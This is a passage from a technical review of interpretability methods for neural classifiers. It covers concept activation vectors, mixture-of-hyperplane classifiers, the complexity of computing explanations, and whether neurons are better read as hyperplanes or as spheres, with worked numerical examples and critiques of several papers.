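The flower with petals 4 cm long and 1.5 cm wide scores 6, and ||w||² is 25, so its petals have to become 0.72 cm shorter and 0.96 cm narrower to reach the boundary. The *setosa* with petals 1.4 cm by 0.2 cm scores −7 and needs 0.84 cm more length and 1.12 cm more width. In both cases the changes are in the ratio 3 to 4, like the weights. Only the distance and the sign depend on the flower, so all flowers on the same side of the boundary need to change in the same direction.

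For the circle, the shortest change follows the line from the centre through the input. If a flower's petals are 5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, the shortest way out of the circle is for them to grow half a centimetre longer. If they are 3 cm long and the same width, it is to become half a centimetre shorter, and if they are 4 cm long and 2.5 cm wide, it is to grow wider. The most typical flower, at the centre, has no single shortest change because every direction is equally short. The rule "move straight towards or away from the centre" is still brief, but applying it requires knowing where both the input and the centre are.

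The hyperplane's fixed direction depends on the units. If petal width is measured in millimetres, the weights become 3 and 0.4, and the shortest change for the first flower is to shorten its petals by 1.97 cm and narrow them by 0.26 mm.

### Concept activation vectors

A weight is useful only if its feature means something, and single pixels and hidden neurons usually don't. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea of a weight to concepts that people choose. To study stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records the activations that both sets produce in one hidden layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's hyperplane and points to the striped side.

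The next step is to measure how much a class depends on the concept. Let h(a) be the network's score for "zebra" when the hidden layer's activation is a. The sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a)·v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate of a. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.4, so a small step towards stripes makes "zebra" more likely. The overall score, called TCAV, is the proportion of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If only a linear layer separates a from the output, the gradient is the same for every picture and the TCAV score must be 0 or 1. In earlier layers the gradient varies, so the concept can help with some zebras and not others.

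Even a random collection of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit each vector many times, typically 500, against new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also tested the method on networks trained with captions written on the pictures. They measured how much each network relied on the image itself by removing the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results.

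One test used a network that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm that indicates a more advanced grade scored fairly high for the mild grade, which fits the network's tendency to rate mild cases as moderate. A doctor consulted for the test said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance for mild cases. She could state the correction this simply because the explanation had the form of a weight.

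### Adding and removing a concept

A direction also allows researchers to change how much of a concept is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes how this works in language models. If v has length 1, the projection α = a·v measures the concept in an activation a, and

a + (α′ − α)v

changes its amount to α′. For a = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), α is 2.6. Setting it to zero gives (1.44, −1.08), and everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

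A concept activation region doesn't offer this directly. One can move an activation towards higher density, but the direction to move in differs from point to point. Shafran and colleagues steered text successfully by moving activations towards a centroid, but this also brings them closer to the centroid in ways unrelated to the concept.

Directions can interfere with one another too. *From Stories to Features* found a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy in one language model, so adding one unit of warmth also adds 0.943 units of empathy.

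### Newer ways to fit the vector

Researchers still use the original method. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained a linear classifier on 243 positive and 243 neutral examples for each concept and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the concept's direction. But the classifier is slow to train on large layers, and many researchers now use a difference of averages instead. *ConEx* (2026), which maps the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output, subtracts the average activation for examples without a concept from the average for examples with it.

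*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the same, subtracting the average of all the pictures. If the two sets are the same size, the resulting hyperplane lies halfway between their averages, so using this concept activation vector amounts to comparing a picture with two prototypes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that their method and the usual classifier find the same direction under strong assumptions, including that both sets of activations spread equally in every direction. They also compared the two on image networks, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones each time. Their method was 46 times faster on average. On ResNet50, it took 1.1 seconds per vector instead of 135.4, and its hyperplanes were 89% accurate instead of 87%.

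The comparison also showed that the older vectors are unstable. When the researchers changed the random pictures, the old method's vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. For the new method, it was 0.60 to 0.83. Some of the older method's variation comes from randomness in its training, but a user who fits only one vector can't notice the variation.

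Averages can mix up concepts that often occur together. *ConceptBasis* (2026) points out that a direction for aeroplanes can also pick up sky, because aeroplanes usually appear against it. The paper fits all the concepts jointly by regression, so that each direction reflects what its own concept contributes when the others stay the same.

No fitting method helps if the concept has no single direction. In the earlier example with four animals at the corners of a square, the tigers and zebras average to the middle of the square, and so do the lions and cows, so the difference between the two averages is zero. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) allows for some concepts that form curves or surfaces. Near any one activation such a shape is almost flat, so a direction can describe small changes there, but it may point the wrong way further along the shape.

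Directions between concepts can also be added together. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) tested whether, in a network that recognises handwritten digits, the vector from 3 to 5 plus the vector from 5 to 8 resembles the vector from 3 to 8. In most cases, the sum was closer to the correct vector than to any other. This happened more often with vectors that Walker fitted to pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two digits than with ordinary concept activation vectors. If each vector were the unscaled difference between two digits' averages, the sum would always be exactly right, because the average for 5 cancels out. The test therefore measures the fitting method as well as the network.

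### Several hyperplanes for each class

One hyperplane can't enclose a cluster, but several can. Prasanth and Sharma (2025), in *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)*, give each class a few planes, and each plane m computes an ordinary score zₘ = wₘ·x + bₘ. The class score is

s = (1/α) log(exp(αz₁) + exp(αz₂) + ...)

which is close to the highest of the plane scores when α is large. Each plane's responsibility is its share of the sum inside the logarithm. If two planes score 2 and 1 and α is 6, the class scores 2.0004 and the first plane has 99.75% of the responsibility. The class with the highest score wins. To explain a decision, one names the winning class and its most responsible plane, then reads that plane's weights.

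Prasanth and Sharma averaged their results over three runs. The table compares GMC with logistic regression, which has one plane per class, and with a support vector machine that uses radial basis functions. The last column gives the average responsibility of the leading plane, where they report it.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | GMC | Support vector machine | Leading plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
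| Iris flowers | 97.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% | |
| Wine | 97.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Breast cancer | 94.7% | 97.0% | 91.2% | 97.2% |
| Stretched clusters | 78.8% | 80.3% | 79.9% | |
| Half-moons | 86.0% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Concentric circles | 48.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Two spirals | 55.8% | 96.8% | 96.7% | |
| Handwritten digits | 90.2% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 99.3% |

GMC is clearly accurate, but logistic regression ties with it on the irises, and a nearest-neighbour classifier does better on the spirals and the digits. The paper's claim that GMC consistently beats linear methods and nearest-neighbour classifiers is therefore too strong.

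GMC is harder to interpret where it gains the most. Prasanth and Sharma attribute its gains on the curved datasets and the digits to a version that first converts the measurements into many random sine and cosine waves. The planes in this version are flat in the space of those waves, so their weights no longer refer to the original measurements. Without the conversion, GMC leads logistic regression by at most 2.3 percentage points on the iris, wine and breast cancer data.

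A second interpretability measure is the entropy of the responsibilities, which is zero when one plane has all the responsibility and 0.69 when two planes share it equally. Average entropy ranged from 0.016 for the digits to 0.074 for breast cancer. Both measures suggest that one plane is enough to explain most decisions, but they partly reflect the setting of α, which rises from 3 to 6 during training. A higher α concentrates responsibility in the leading plane even if the plane scores don't change.

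The records of which plane led also contradict Prasanth and Sharma's explanation that GMC uses more planes for complicated digits such as 8 than for simple ones such as 1. In their figures, only two planes ever led for 8, while three led for 1.

Responsibility is more informative for some decisions than for others. Suppose an outer class has four planes with the scores x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂, and an inner class has one plane that always scores 1. The point (2, 0.5) belongs to the outer class because x₁ is greater than 1, so one plane explains the decision. The point (0.5, 0.3) belongs to the inner class because all four outer planes score less than 1. The inner class's plane has 100% of the responsibility, but it explains nothing about the decision because its score is the same everywhere. With a sphere, a single statement about distance would explain the second decision.

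### How hard explanations are to compute

Interpretability can also mean that a computer can find an explanation quickly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare classifiers on this basis in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, without claiming that it is the definitive meaning. The explanations they consider are the fewest features that must change to reverse a decision, and the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are.

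Suppose a neuron flags flu if

6·fever + 3·cough + rash − 4·vaccinated − 5

is at least zero, where each feature is 0 or 1. An unvaccinated patient with a fever and a cough scores 4. The fever supports this answer by 6, the lack of a vaccination by 4 and the cough by 3. Without the fever the score would be −2, so one change is enough. The two strongest supports, fever and no vaccination, guarantee a score of at least 1 and form the smallest sufficient reason. Ranking the features in this way always works for a single hyperplane.

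The table gives the known results for several classifiers. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are, as most computer scientists believe, even harder than NP-complete ones.

| Classifier | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperplane | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One sphere | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Hyperplanes that vote | NP-complete with two | Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five |
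| Nearest stored example | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Network with hidden layers | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Some questions are hard to answer even about one hyperplane. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting the possible patients with a fever whom the neuron would flag is as hard as it is for a whole network, although a program can efficiently approximate the number for the neuron. Questions about all patients at once also vary in difficulty. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) proves that a computer needs very little memory to check whether every flagged patient must have a fever. In this example every flagged patient must, because a patient without a fever scores at most 3 + 1 − 5 = −1. By contrast, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set of features determines the answer for every patient is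 coNP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

One kind of explanation is easy to find for any monotonic classifier, even if its inner workings are hidden. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives a fast method for finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, though it may not be the smallest. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how the method works. The program makes two copies of the input. For each feature in turn, it sets the feature to its lowest value in one copy and its highest in the other. If both copies still get the original answer, the feature can vary freely. Otherwise, the program restores the feature's original value in both copies.

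This method would fail on the circle. The flower with petals 2 cm long and 1.5 cm wide lies outside the circle. If its length varies from 2 to 6 cm, it is outside at both extremes, so the program would classify length as irrelevant, even though the flower is at the centre of the circle when its petals are 4 cm long.

For a sphere, the argument rests on additivity instead. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that both questions in the table take polynomial time for additive models whose terms are simple polynomials, and a sphere's terms are quadratic. Only the highest and lowest values of each term are needed. For a sphere, a term is highest at the feature value nearest the centre and lowest at the value farthest from it. If petal width ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 cm, a length of 4.5 cm is enough to keep a flower inside the circle, because even the width farthest from the centre leaves an output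 of 0.5. With yes-or-no features, the sphere is a hyperplane, since x² equals x when x is 0 or 1. The time needed to compute these explanations therefore gives no reason to prefer a single hyperplane to a single sphere.

Combining surfaces makes explanations hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves this for hyperplanes that vote. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target T. One hyperplane can test whether a sum is at least T and another whether it is at most T, so finding an input that passes both tests solves the problem.

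GMC adds up scores instead of counting votes, but the same construction works. Let s be a weighted sum of yes-or-no features with whole-number weights. Suppose one class has two planes that score s − T and T − s, and the other class always scores ½. With α = 6, the second class wins only when s = T. Even if each plane is readable, a computer may not be able to find a short reason for their joint decision.

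In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the classification, is NP-hard even if only the nearest example counts. Their programs still found explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes. One explanation showed that changing 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 4 makes the classifier label it a 9.

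The smallest change is easy to find when it is measured by Euclidean distance, because the boundary halfway between two examples is a hyperplane. Each class's region is then a union of flat-sided pieces, and a program can find the nearest point of each piece in polynomial time. If distance is instead the sum of the differences in each feature, the boundary can bend, and finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete.

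## The case that one network can be read both ways

A classifier that picks the nearer of two stored examples has a flat boundary, so its answers alone don't reveal that it measures distances. Likewise, anyone can rewrite a classifier that compares weighted sums as one that compares an input with a set of spheres, without changing any of its answers. On this view, "planar" and "spherical" often describe a person's chosen reading of the weights rather than a property of the network.

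### Spheres behind flat boundaries

A linear classifier for several classes gives each class k a weight vector wₖ and a bias bₖ, and chooses the class with the largest score wₖ·x + bₖ. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, give each class a sphere with its centre at wₖ and a squared radius of

rₖ² = ||wₖ||² + 2bₖ

Multiplying out then gives

||x − wₖ||² − rₖ² = ||x||² − 2(wₖ·x + bₖ)

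Geometers call the left side the power of the point x. It is −2 times the output of a hypersphere neuron with the same centre and radius and a scale factor of 1. Because ||x||² is the same for every class, the class with the largest score has the smallest power. Assigning each point to the sphere for which its power is smallest produces a power diagram, which has flat boundaries even though spheres define it.

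Suppose w₁ = (1, 0), b₁ = 0, w₂ = (0, 1) and b₂ = 0.5. The first circle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, and the second has centre (0, 1) and radius √2.

| Input | Score 1 | Score 2 | Power 1 | Power 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | class 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | tie |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.75 | −1.15 | class 2 |

The boundary is the line x₁ = x₂ + 0.5, which runs through the two points where the circles cross. The last input is 0.5 from the centre of class 1 and 0.92 from the centre of class 2, but it belongs to class 2 because class 2's circle is larger. An input can cross either circle without changing class, so neither circle is a decision surface.

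Both descriptions also give the same probabilities. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Replacing each score with minus half the power multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

### When two spheres meet in a line

The same cancellation works for sphere neurons. If two hypersphere neurons have equal scale factors and the larger output wins, their boundary is

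2(c₁ − c₂)·x = ||c₁||² − ||c₂||² + r₂² − r₁²

which is a hyperplane. For the two circles above, it is again the line x₁ = x₂ + 0.5. An output layer of sphere neurons with equal scale factors is therefore a linear classifier, although someone could draw its spheres and call it spherical.

When the scale factors are unequal, the ||x||² terms don't fully cancel, so the boundary is curved. If the first neuron's scale factor is 2 and the second's is 1, the same two circles produce a circular boundary with centre (2, −1) and radius 2, and class 1 lies inside it. Neither neuron is centred at (2, −1), so even with a curved boundary, a reader who looks up the learned centres won't find the middle of the class's region.

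### The centres can move

The spheres of a linear classifier have a serious weakness as an explanation, because the classifier's behaviour determines the direction from one centre to the other but not where either centre is. Adding the same vector u to every wₖ moves every centre by u, but it also adds u·x to every score, so no decision or probability changes. With u = (3, 0), the centres in the example become (4, 0) and (3, 1) and the radii become 4 and about 3.3, but the boundary is still x₁ = x₂ + 0.5.

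The decisions don't determine the distances between the centres either. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022) puts the centres at ½wₖ. If every bias equals −¼||wₖ||², the radii are all equal and the classifier picks the nearest centre. For the same weights, Balestriero and colleagues' formula puts the centres at wₖ, twice as far from the origin, and usually gives them different radii. Both describe the same classifier correctly. Adding the same number to every squared radius also leaves the decisions unchanged.

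A person can use this freedom to make the picture more attractive. In the example, u = (0.5, 0) gives centres (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) with equal radii, so the classifier can be read as a comparison with two examples. A linear classifier of the three iris species with four measurements can likewise be presented as a comparison with three "typical flowers", as long as its three weight vectors don't lie on one line. But infinitely many such trios fit the same classifier, and most contain no plausible flower. The most lifelike trio would make a good illustration, but its resemblance to real flowers would come from the person who chose it.

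### Power diagrams in deep networks

Balestriero and colleagues extended the equivalence to networks with hidden layers. In a layer that uses the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero, each neuron is either active or inactive, and every combination of active neurons has its own region of the input space. The centre of that region is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and the squared radius is the squared length of the centre plus twice the sum of the active biases.

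If the two weight vectors from the example belong to a ReLU layer, the centre is (0, 0) for the region where neither neuron is active, (1, 0) or (0, 1) where only one is, and (1, 1) where both are. A region's centre can lie outside the region. For example, (1, 0) is the centre for inputs that activate only the first neuron, but at (1, 0) itself the second neuron's sum is 0.5, so both are active.

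Each further layer divides every existing region with another power diagram. A program can find the centre of the region containing any input by adding up the gradients of the layer's outputs, which takes one backward pass through the network. In a network trained on small photographs, Balestriero and colleagues found that the centres moved further from their regions as depth increased. They also report that no region contained more than one image in networks of standard size. A centre can't be the typical member of a group if it lies outside its region and the region holds at most one image.

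In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) applied the same formulas to TopK sparse autoencoders. A unit's encoder weights become its centre, and the active units are the k with the smallest power. They also proved the converse, that any set of centres and radii used this way gives the encoder of a TopK autoencoder. Since Hindupur and colleagues had already rewritten the distance-based SpaDE as a standard encoder, researchers can describe either design in terms of distances to centres or as a standard encoder.

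*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for features in the centres instead of the activations. In one test, the researchers coloured pictures of clothing and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the type of garment. A linear classifier could read the colour from the network's activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task. It could read the colour from the centres only to the extent that the colour helped the network. The researchers also found that classifiers of true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B generalised better to new datasets when built from centres than when built from activations.

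The results from Walker and colleagues are good evidence that the centres carry useful information, but not that the spheres do. Each centre is a sum of gradients, which someone reading the network as hyperplanes would call the local weights. Walker and colleagues look for straight lines and directions among the centres and leave the radii for future work. Since a sphere needs a radius as well as a centre, their results don't depend on spheres and would be the same if the centres were called local weights.

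### Small outputs as close matches

Researchers usually interpret a neuron's output as the strength of a feature, so a large output means that the feature is present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024) proposes that linear layers instead measure distance from a learned reference, so a small output means a close match.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the middle of a cloud of data, counted in standard deviations. Along one axis v of the cloud, with mean μ and variance λ, it is

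|v·(x − μ)| / √λ = |w·x + b|, where w = v/√λ and b = −v·μ/√λ

This is a standard neuron with the absolute value as its activation function. For the petal neuron 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12, the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the standard deviation is 0.2 cm. The *setosa* that scored −7 is therefore seven standard deviations from the reference.

That reference is a whole line, so a flower with petals 2.4 cm long and 1.2 cm wide has a distance of zero, and so does one with petals 3.2 cm by 0.6 cm. The full Mahalanobis distance combines all the axes of the cloud, so its surfaces of equal distance are ellipsoids around the mean, while those of a single neuron, which covers only one axis, are pairs of parallel planes. Oursland's proposal reverses the meaning of large and small outputs, but it doesn't turn the plane into a sphere or supply a typical example.

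A network would not have to learn the data cloud's own axes, because many other sets of directions standardise the data equally well. Oursland still expects the learned hyperplanes to pass through the cloud's mean, a prediction that someone could check.

### Disturbing the hidden layer

In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) tested the idea on networks with one hidden layer that recognise handwritten digits. After training, he multiplied, capped or shifted the hidden neurons' sums. Multiplying or capping mainly affects large values, so it should affect accuracy if the network relies on strength. Shifting moves the zero point, which should affect accuracy if the network relies on distance. The table gives the average accuracy on the training images over 20 runs.

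| Change to the hidden neurons | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Multiply by 10 | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 98.1% | 99.98% |
| Multiply by 0.01 | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Cap at 50% of the maximum | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Cap at 10% of the maximum | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Shift up by 10% of the range | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Shift up by 25% of the range | 81.6% | 23.4% |

Oursland concludes that both networks rely mainly on distance, but the multiplication test could hardly have given a different result, whatever the neurons had learned. Multiplying every hidden output by 0.1 multiplies every class score by 0.1, except for the part that comes from the output layer's biases, so the scores stay in nearly the same order. The drop at 0.01 is what one would expect once the biases start to outweigh the rest of the score.

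The shifts harm the networks, as we would expect on either reading. If a large output means that a feature is present, raising all the outputs makes absent features look present. The harshest cap even counts against the distance reading, because it preserves the differences near zero and the absolute-value network still loses 29 points. Oursland acknowledges he can't rule out the usual reading, because nobody has defined precisely what a strength-based feature is.

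### Forcing a network to use distance

In a second set of experiments, Oursland (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, built the two readings into the output layer. The training loss rewards a high final score for the correct class. Applying an activation function to the scores makes them non-negative, so the correct class needs a large output. Reversing the sign afterwards means that it needs a small one, like a distance. He also tried a layer called OffsetL2, which computes a true distance from a learned point for each class:

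yᵢ = ||αᵢ ⊙ (x − μᵢ)||

The symbol ⊙ means each coordinate has its own weight, so the surfaces of equal distance are ellipsoids. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, for each hidden-layer activation function.

| Output layer | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Correct class must be large | 56.3% | 96.0% |
| Correct class must be small | 96.5% | 92.3% |
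| OffsetL2, correct class farthest from its point | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| OffsetL2, correct class nearest to its point | 97.4% | 97.6% |

If networks were biased toward distances, the third row should show better results than the second. It does for ReLU, but the second row does better for the absolute value, and Oursland calls the results more complex than he expected. The ReLU failure also has a simpler cause. For each output neuron, nine tenths of the images belong to other classes, so training pushes most scores below zero, where ReLU blocks any further correction. A third of the output neurons were not active for any image.

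OffsetL2 did best, by about one point over the ordinary ReLU network, though its output layer has about twice as many parameters. Its two versions matter more for interpretation. In one, the correct class is the one whose learned centre is closest to the layer's input, so the centre could serve as a prototype. In the other, the correct class is the one whose centre is farthest away, so the centre marks a place where examples of that class are not found. Both versions are equally accurate, so a layer that computes distances can still have centres that are the opposite of typical examples.

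### A sparse autoencoder without a decoder

Oursland then used the distance reading to design a network. His starting point was a result about training in Oursland (2025), *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*. If units output distances d₁, d₂ and so on, the loss

−log(exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + ...)

is low when at least one unit is close to the input. Its gradient with respect to each distance is that unit's share of the sum. For distances of 0, 1 and 2, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so training adjusts the closest unit most. Statisticians use the same shares when they fit a mixture of clusters to data. The identity is pure algebra and would hold if the numbers weren't distances.

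Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, applies this loss to a single ReLU layer. On its own, the loss allows every unit to output a constant zero. Mixture models avoid a similar collapse with a term that penalises clusters for shrinking. Oursland replaces that term with two penalties, one on units whose output barely varies and one on units that duplicate each other. In a layer of 64 units trained on handwritten digits with the loss alone, all 64 output only zero. Adding the first penalty made them active but nearly identical, and adding the second reduced the measure of duplication from 1,875 to 29.

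A linear classifier given the outputs of the new network's units recognised 93.4% of test digits, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and about 92% for the raw pixels. The new network had half as many parameters as the autoencoder but reconstructed the images much less accurately, with an error of 0.143 against 0.026. Its weights looked like digits, while the ordinary encoder's looked mostly like noise. However, the comparison left out the decoder, where an ordinary autoencoder keeps much of its structure.

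The distance loss may not be the cause of these results. Training with only the two penalties also left no dead units and slightly less duplication (28), and Oursland did not measure digit recognition for that version. He also switches between the two readings. He counts a unit as active when its output is above zero, and praises the network because only 17 of the 64 units are active for a typical image. But if the output is a distance, zero is a perfect match, so a typical image matches the other 47 units perfectly. A separate measure of how evenly the units share each image is consistent with this, since its value of 3.85 is what an even split among 47 units would give. The digit-shaped weights are easier to read in the usual way, as patterns that make a unit respond strongly.

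### What could tell the readings apart

Oursland writes that "the computation is unchanged in either reading", so comparing answers, probabilities or accuracy gives no reason to prefer one reading of a given network over the other. The sign of a hidden neuron's output gives no reason either, because the next layer can reverse it with a negative weight.

The two readings can predict different outputs for the same data. If a neuron measures distance from a class, that class's examples should produce outputs near zero, with the hyperplane running through or beside them. If it measures strength, they should produce large outputs. A researcher can plot the outputs to check, but must first decide which class the neuron stands for. Oursland also allows a neuron with large outputs for the digit 3 to count as measuring distance from every digit except 3, which means that no plot could be evidence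 against the distance reading.

Moving an input beyond a supposed centre is a better test. In the linear example, class 1 leads by 0.5 at its supposed centre, (1, 0), and by 9.5 at (10, 0), so the classifier's behaviour gives no reason to call (1, 0) a centre. With the unequal scale factors, (1, 0) belongs to class 1 but (10, 0) belongs to class 2, because class 1 lies inside a circle. The difference is clearest for inputs far from all the data. Oursland points out that a softmax classifier must still assign them to a class, possibly with high confidence, whereas a classifier that kept the actual distances could reject them. In a network with hidden layers, many flat pieces can also enclose a class, so passing this test would show that the class has a limited region, but not that the neurons are spherical.

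## Whether the learned weights determine the spheres

A linear classifier's centres can move without changing any decision, because the squared length of the input cancels when one compares two scores. In a single hypersphere neuron nothing cancels. Multiplying out its formula, with the scale factor γ included, gives

γX·S = −½γ||x||² + γc·x + ½γ(r² − ||c||²)

Knowing this output for every input is enough to work out γ from its curvature, then c from its slope at the origin, and then r² from its value there. The centre, radius and scale factor of a single hypersphere neuron are therefore identifiable, meaning that no other values give the same outputs.

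Each geometric neuron in *Embed Me If You Can* also adds up the weighted results of several spheres and passes the sum to a second layer of spheres. As a result, many different sets of spheres can produce exactly the same outputs. This follows from the published formulas, although Melnyk and colleagues do not discuss it.

### Imaginary, inverted and distant spheres

Some learned spheres are hard to draw even when the weights determine them, such as a sphere with an imaginary radius, which contains no points. Banarer and colleagues argue that such a sphere therefore "does not produce spurious solutions", and Melnyk and colleagues concede that it lacks a geometric interpretation. It still affects the result in a geometric neuron. With a squared radius of −1 and a scale factor of 1, it contributes −½(1 + d²), where d is the distance from an input point to the centre. This contribution falls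 as the point moves away from the centre, as it would for any sphere.

A negative scale factor is less of a problem, because the reader only needs to know that inside and outside have swapped. Melnyk and colleagues point out that this swap is a conformal transformation, which means it preserves angles.

A scale factor near zero makes the centre unstable. In the petal example, a last weight of 0.01 puts the centre at (300, 400), and changing it to −0.01 moves the centre ten metres, to (−300, −400). The surface barely moves near real petals, so a small sample of flowers could hardly show which weight is right. Melnyk and colleagues explain that points and planes need different kinds of normalisation in ordinary projective geometry. A similar rule would help here, with nearly flat spheres read as planes that have a direction and a distance, which avoids dividing by the last weight.

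The radius also depends on the activation function. Banarer and colleagues consider a neuron followed by an S-shaped function with steepness λ, which must give more than 1 − ε for an example inside the sphere. If the scale factor is positive, this requires

r² > d² + (2/(λγ)) ln((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, the squared radius must exceed the squared distance by 4.39 if λ is 1, but only by 1.10 if λ is 4. The same examples can therefore lead to a larger sphere when the function is less steep, unless the scale factor grows to compensate. A learned radius can thus depend on the function's steepness as well as on how far the class extends.

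### Several radii, one number

For a geometric neuron, collecting the radii in one place gives

z = −½ Σ γᵢ||xᵢ − cᵢ||² + ½ Σ γᵢrᵢ²

The squared terms in the output determine each scale factor, and the linear terms then determine each centre. But the radii appear only in the last sum, which is a single number, so if one radius grows, another can change to keep the sum the same.

Suppose a neuron takes two points and has a circle for each, centred at (0, 0) and (3, 0), both with a scale factor of 1. The first point is at (1.5, 0) and the second at (3, 1.5), so each is 1.5 from the centre of its circle.

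| Squared radii | First point | Second point | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | outside, −0.625 | inside, 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 1 | inside, 0.875 | outside, −0.625 | 0.25 |
| −2 and 7 | no circle, −2.125 | inside, 2.375 | 0.25 |

The outputs also agree for every other pair of points, because the squared radii always add up to 5. Whether the first point lies inside its circle therefore depends on how one divides the 5 between the squared radii, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine that division.

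This affects the Tetris drawings. In one of them, a sphere separates a point of the corner shape, with a value of about 39, from the matching point of the square, with a value of about −51. Raising the squared radius by 110 would change these values to about 94 and 4, putting both points inside the sphere, and another sphere of the same neuron could offset this change. The gap of 90 between the two values would stay the same. The network treats the two points differently, and the gap and the scale factor determine by how much. But the surface drawn between them could be elsewhere.

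The isometry test on the moved Tetris shapes cannot detect this problem, because each of these sets of circles gives the same output when the circles and the points move together.

### What training does with the spare weights

In the raw weights, each sphere has an entry bᵢ = ½γᵢ(||cᵢ||² − rᵢ²), which multiplies the constant −1 in the embedded point. The neuron subtracts the sum of these entries, so changing any of them by the same small amount has the same effect on the output. They therefore all have the same gradient, the quantity training uses to adjust each weight. Plain gradient descent changes them by equal amounts, so the differences between them stay the same as before training.

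Melnyk and colleagues used Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight according to its past gradients, so weights with identical gradients take identical steps. They kept Adam's default settings, which don't include weight decay, and PyTorch's default starting values for linear layers. For a neuron with 20 weights, those starting values are random numbers between about −0.22 and 0.22.

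The random differences can change the drawing substantially, because rᵢ² = ||cᵢ||² − 2bᵢ/γᵢ. Changing bᵢ by 0.2 changes the squared radius by 0.4 if the scale factor γᵢ is 1, but by 40 if it is 0.01.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, would gradually remove the differences between the entries, but it would not make the radii meaningful, because they would still depend on where the origin was placed. In the two-circle example the entries total 2, so equal entries would be 1 each. If the rest of the neuron stayed the same, the squared radii would be −2 and 7, which makes one circle imaginary. Moving the origin to the midpoint between the centres of the same neuron puts them at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and equal entries then give both circles a squared radius of 2.5.

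### The surface that the neuron does have

A geometric neuron switches sign where

Σ γᵢ||xᵢ − cᵢ||² = Σ γᵢrᵢ²

This single equation in the coordinates of all the points together defines a quadric, a surface whose equation has no powers higher than squares. In the example it is a sphere in four dimensions, with centre (0, 0, 3, 0) and squared radius 5. Unequal positive scale factors would stretch it into an ellipsoid. If some scale factors are positive and others negative, the surface extends to infinity. *Steerable 3D Spherical Neurons* describes both hypersphere and geometric neurons as having spherical decision surfaces, but for a geometric neuron with several points this is true only if its scale factors are equal.

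One can still draw an accurate sphere for each point of a particular input. Holding the other points still, the first point changes the neuron's answer when it crosses a sphere around c₁ with squared radius

(Σ γᵢrᵢ² − γ₂d₂² − γ₃d₃² − ...) / γ₁

where d₂, d₃ and so on are the other points' distances from their centres. In the example this is 5 − 2.25 = 2.75, so the radius is 1.66. The first point is inside, which agrees with the positive output. Moving the second point to (3, 2) shrinks the first circle's radius to 1, leaving the first point outside, and the output becomes −0.625. This kind of drawing gives the right answer for any way of splitting the radii, but it needs a new set of spheres for every input.

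### Rotating the hidden layer

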